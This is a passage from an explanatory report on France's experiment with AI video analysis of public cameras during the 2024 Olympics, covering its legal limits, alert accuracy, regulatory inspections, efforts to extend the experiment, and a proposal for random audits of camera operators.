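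The law said that prefects "may" withdraw an authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold. In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the scheme but ruled that prefects must withdraw the authorisation immediately in that case.

The evaluation committee had an independent chair, a group of members of parliament and outside experts, and a group representing the services that used the software, including the Paris police. Those services also supplied most of the figures, which could have biased the results in the software's favor. The results were still rather unflattering, which makes them more credible.

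### What the software detected

From April to December 2024, four operators used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and with about 800 cameras. The Paris police, the Paris transport company RATP and the national railway SNCF used a product from Wintics, and the city of Cannes tested software from Videtics.

The table gives RATP's alerts during the Olympics, SNCF's alerts over 56 days at six events, and police alerts during the Paralympics. The police kept no statistics during the Olympics.

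| What the software looked for | Alerts | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in a forbidden zone | RATP: 1,546, of which 324 false; SNCF: 893, of which 233 false | Fairly well; the most useful function |
| Movement the wrong way | Police: 21, none false | Well, but on few cases |
| Overcrowding | RATP: 346, of which 41 false; police: 401, of which 42 false | Fairly well, but staff nearby could usually see the crowd |
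| Crowd movements | Police: 2, none false | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned objects | RATP: 193, of which 151 false; SNCF: 629, of which 423 false | Poorly |
| Weapons | Cannes only; no separate count | Better in later tests, but still with many false alerts |
| Fires | Police: 7, of which 3 false | Very poorly |
| A person on the ground | No count; the police dropped it after the set-up phase | Very poorly |

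The software mistook benches, cleaning buckets and puddles for abandoned luggage. Of SNCF's 270 alerts about objects during the Olympics, 168 were false and another 81 concerned cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. The software sometimes classified people sitting still, including homeless people, as objects. It also mistook illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

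Cannes had the worst start. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute, with one police officer per shift to handle them. Officers processed 25,639 alerts, and none of those required anyone to intervene. The city later chose its cameras more carefully and raised the alert thresholds, and officers found the system much more manageable. The system's one notable success was detecting a sword at the Christmas market, a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

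Many alerts were correct but useless. RATP's software often detected the company's own staff in tunnels. It produced 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, true and false, and staff passed only 14 of them to the security control room. The staff clearly didn't treat each alert as an instruction, which is some evidence against the human rights commission's worry.

Few alerts led to action on the ground. The police intervened once because of the software and SNCF seven times. RATP referred 62 cases to its control room over the whole experiment and describes them all as operational interventions, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, only some led to one. The committee considered the overall number extremely low for the resources involved, which included about €886,000 for the software contract.

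SNCF's best argument is that a single intervention can matter greatly. One alert revealed a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was willing to crawl under a train. The person could have died, and an accident could have stopped trains to London for hours.

The experiment may also understate how useful the software would be on an ordinary day. Paris was so full of police during the Games that someone usually noticed a problem before the software flagged it. The software was more helpful at the water sports venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large area, closed to the public, that patrols could not cover continuously.

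Operators rarely measured how many real events the software missed, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The committee wanted staff to leave a bag or walk into a forbidden zone and check whether the software raised an alert. This test is easy to run, and without it nobody can tell whether the two crowd movements the police recorded were the only ones that occurred.

### Did operators keep to the list?

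The Comité d'évaluation found no use of the software beyond the permitted places, events and purposes. Some operators may have been more cautious than they needed to be. RATP refused to test crowd detection with its own staff in a closed station because it wasn't sure the law allowed this.

When fibre-optic cables near a château in the Paris region were damaged three nights in a row, the police considered using the software to detect anyone approaching at night. They decided that the law probably didn't permit it. An officer who watched the ordinary video found that a beech marten had caused the damage.

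The finding of no violations is moderately strong evidence that there were none. The committee made many visits and spoke to the staff using the software, but it relied on operators to report where they were running it, and early in the Olympics the police did not report some sites in time. The police also kept their log of alerts by hand in a spreadsheet.

The public was also poorly informed. On 25 July 2024, the prefect signed the authorisation for the start of the Olympics, but published it five days later, when the software was already running. Anyone who wanted to challenge it in court lost those five days. Operators put up notices, but many were so small that even people who knew about the experiment often missed them. Only 32 people viewed SNCF's web page about the experiment during the Games.

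### BriefCam and the recordings

The closed list applies to live analysis. Police can also run software on recorded video in criminal investigations, under a separate law and with judicial supervision. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that interior ministry services and some municipalities were using BriefCam software that included facial recognition. CNIL responded by inspecting four of the ministry's services and eight municipalities (CNIL, 2024).

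In December 2024 the CNIL formally ordered the ministry and six municipalities to correct breaches of the rules. According to the Comité d'évaluation's summary of the decision, the CNIL considered analysis of recordings lawful in principle. It found that police did not use the facial recognition function, though it had learned of one case in a criminal investigation. But the ministry had not treated BriefCam as subject to the rules for investigative software until 2023. It had sent the CNIL some required compliance documents late, in some cases years after police started using the software, and had not sent others.

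On facial recognition, this is milder than the press report might have led people to expect. The late paperwork is more worrying than it sounds, because the CNIL can hardly supervise software the police haven't told it about. The case also shows the limit of a closed list that covers only one kind of analysis. The law can forbid live software from looking for the owner of a suitcase, while detectives use other software to search recordings from the same cameras.

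Some local authorities may also be ignoring the 2023 law. The department of Loire-Atlantique put AI cameras on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023 and went to court when the prefecture objected. In a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent of the technology said some cities already had such tools unlawfully.

### The end date and the attempts to move it

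The law set the experiment to end on 31 March 2025. In January 2025, the committee issued its report and declined to recommend either ending or extending the experiment, saying that choice was political. A Sénat inquiry found the results too limited and patchy to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, but saw several reasons to extend the experiment, including the unanimous support of the system's users.

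Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the constitutional court rejected the amendment because it had no connection, even indirect, with the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the cameras. The court based its decision on procedure, not privacy. The experiment's original end date had already passed, so the power had lapsed.

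Article 35 of the government's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then offered another way to renew the experiment, until the end of 2027. The Senate adopted the bill, and a committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, examined the article on 10 December 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 21*, 2025). Deputies rejected at least two amendments that would have deleted the article. In *Amendement n° CL22*, Molac and Huwart (2025) argued that the technology had not proved itself and that renewal would normalise mass surveillance. Martin, Panot and colleagues (2025) opposed renewal "until 2027" and beyond in *Amendement n° 249*.

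Under the bill, the power would expire at the end of 2027, but the actual date depends on the law as enacted. The end of 2027 is an odd date for an Olympic measure, because it falls more than two years before the 2030 Games. If legislators want to use the software at those Games, they will have to renew the experiment again.

Left-wing deputies also proposed an amendment to a later bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would have required ten working days between the publication of an authorisation and the start of the analysis. This would have given opponents time to go to court, which they did not have in July 2024.

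### Requests for a longer list

Nearly everyone who used the software wanted to do more with it. The Comité d'évaluation recorded these requests without endorsing them:

| Who asked | What they wanted to add |
|---|---|
| RATP and its staff | Fights, unlicensed street sellers, following a person without biometrics, permanent authorisation in some places |
| SNCF video operators | Violence, vandalism, automatic searches for people, help with later investigations |
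| Paris police officers | Everyday use, and possibly protests, such as a march that suddenly changes direction |
| Cannes police | Tracking number plates, and searches for a white lorry or a red car |
| The government's Olympics office | Permanent use for everyday security, with more event types and simpler procedures |

Some of these would change the system much more than others. Detecting a fight is close to the original purpose of protecting people from harm. Following a person from camera to camera would turn software that detects events into software that tracks people, even without facial recognition. The committee asked whether the law should allow matching by clothing colour. This could help reunite a traveller with a suitcase, but police could also use it to follow a protester in a yellow coat.

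In June 2024, a judge at France's Council of State refused to suspend a CNIL finding that software for spotting suspicious gestures in shops was unlawful. *Sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026) reports on a bill to protect shopkeepers with "digital tools". If those tools include gesture detection, the bill would extend AI video analysis to shops, which the 2023 law did not cover.

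### Is repeated renewal function creep?

Critics feared from the start that the experiment would only expand. La Quadrature du Net told the committee that the Olympics were a pretext and that officials already planned to make the system permanent. Some facts support this view. In June 2023, less than a month after the law passed and before any tests, the Senate adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public places. In September 2024, four months before the evaluation came out, the Paris police chief told deputies that he would push for renewal. The CNIL had warned in 2019 that experiments should not be a way to get people used to intrusive surveillance.

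On another view, France did what opponents of function creep usually ask for. Parliament debated a published text, named the permitted uses and commissioned an evaluation. Each extension needed another vote, and the constitutional court stopped one that legislators had attached to an unrelated bill. The public also seems to approve. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% supported AI cameras that detect risky situations without identifying anyone, although 62% thought that AI would make general surveillance normal. Only one in five said they knew exactly what the experiment was.

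Renewing the same list for the same kinds of event is not function creep in Koops's sense, because the use stays the same and legislators discuss it openly. Adding searches for people would be a much bigger change, though it might look small as one more item on a list of eight. As in Sweden, legislators can openly vote for a series of changes that together amount to something they would have rejected at the start.

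The Senate inquiry's reasoning is a more immediate problem. A sunset clause is supposed to put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the power. If inconclusive results justify an extension, a weak evaluation helps the power survive, and operators have little reason to run tests that might count against it. Parliament could avoid this by setting the conditions for renewal in advance, such as a maximum share of false alerts and a minimum share of staged events detected. Functions that failed, such as fire detection, would then lapse, while intrusion detection would continue.

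### Spot audits for AI cameras

An evaluation every year or two cannot catch someone who misuses a camera on a single occasion. Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed unannounced audits to catch such misuse. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design, which Fujii intends for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously.

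A city would run its own AI system behind a firewall controlled by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any output left the system, the operator would have to declare which cameras it came from, what period it covered and what it was for. The Recorder would compare this declaration with the legal rules and write its decision in a ledger that is hard to alter. Because the Recorder could not see the output, it could not spy on anyone, but it also could not check whether the declaration was true.

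An operator might claim to need footage to find a missing child and then use it for something else. The Recorder would approve the request because the stated purpose is allowed. An inspector who arrived unannounced would compare the declaration with what the operator released. If they didn't match, the inspector could use the ledger to identify who had made the request, and that operator could face a fine, prosecution or public exposure.

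Fujii wants the expected cost of misuse to exceed its benefit:

Chance of getting caught × penalty > benefit of misuse

If inspectors checked one release in 50 at random and recognised every false declaration they saw, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the benefit to deter a single misuse. Someone who misused the system 50 times would have about a 64% chance of being caught at least once. Random audits are therefore much better at catching repeated misuse than at deterring a single improper search, unless the penalty is severe.

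A clean result would also not rule out improper releases. If inspectors checked 300 random releases and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all releases were improper. In a system with 100,000 releases, that could still mean nearly 1,000 improper ones. The check would miss cases where an operator released the right footage for a genuine search and a colleague later reused it for another purpose, because the declaration and the release would still match.

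The audit does not cover some other weaknesses. Someone who got around the firewall would leave no record, so the city would still need ordinary computer security. The operators might gain influence over the Recorder. The system could also perfectly enforce discriminatory rules if a city adopted them.

France could try a simpler version fairly easily, because the prefect's authorisation already works as a declaration. An inspector could visit a control room during a concert and check which cameras the software was analysing, which of the eight events it was looking for, and at what hours. The inspector could also ask a colleague to leave a suitcase on a platform, to test both the software and the operator.

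Fujii has not settled how often inspectors should visit or how heavy the penalties should be, and thinks both should depend on experience. He has not named an existing institution to act as the Recorder, but suggests a judicial body or one between the courts and the administration.

It is also unclear whether residents would accept such a system. Fujii counts people as accepting it only if they say they do, give a reason such as a benefit or the absence of harm, and do not change their routes, what they say or whether they join assemblies. In an earlier experiment, he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents' opinions were positive, but he did not measure whether their behavior changed. He now proposes anonymous surveys to find out. Counting pedestrians before and after the cameras are installed would also help, since people who avoid cameras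 may avoid surveys too.
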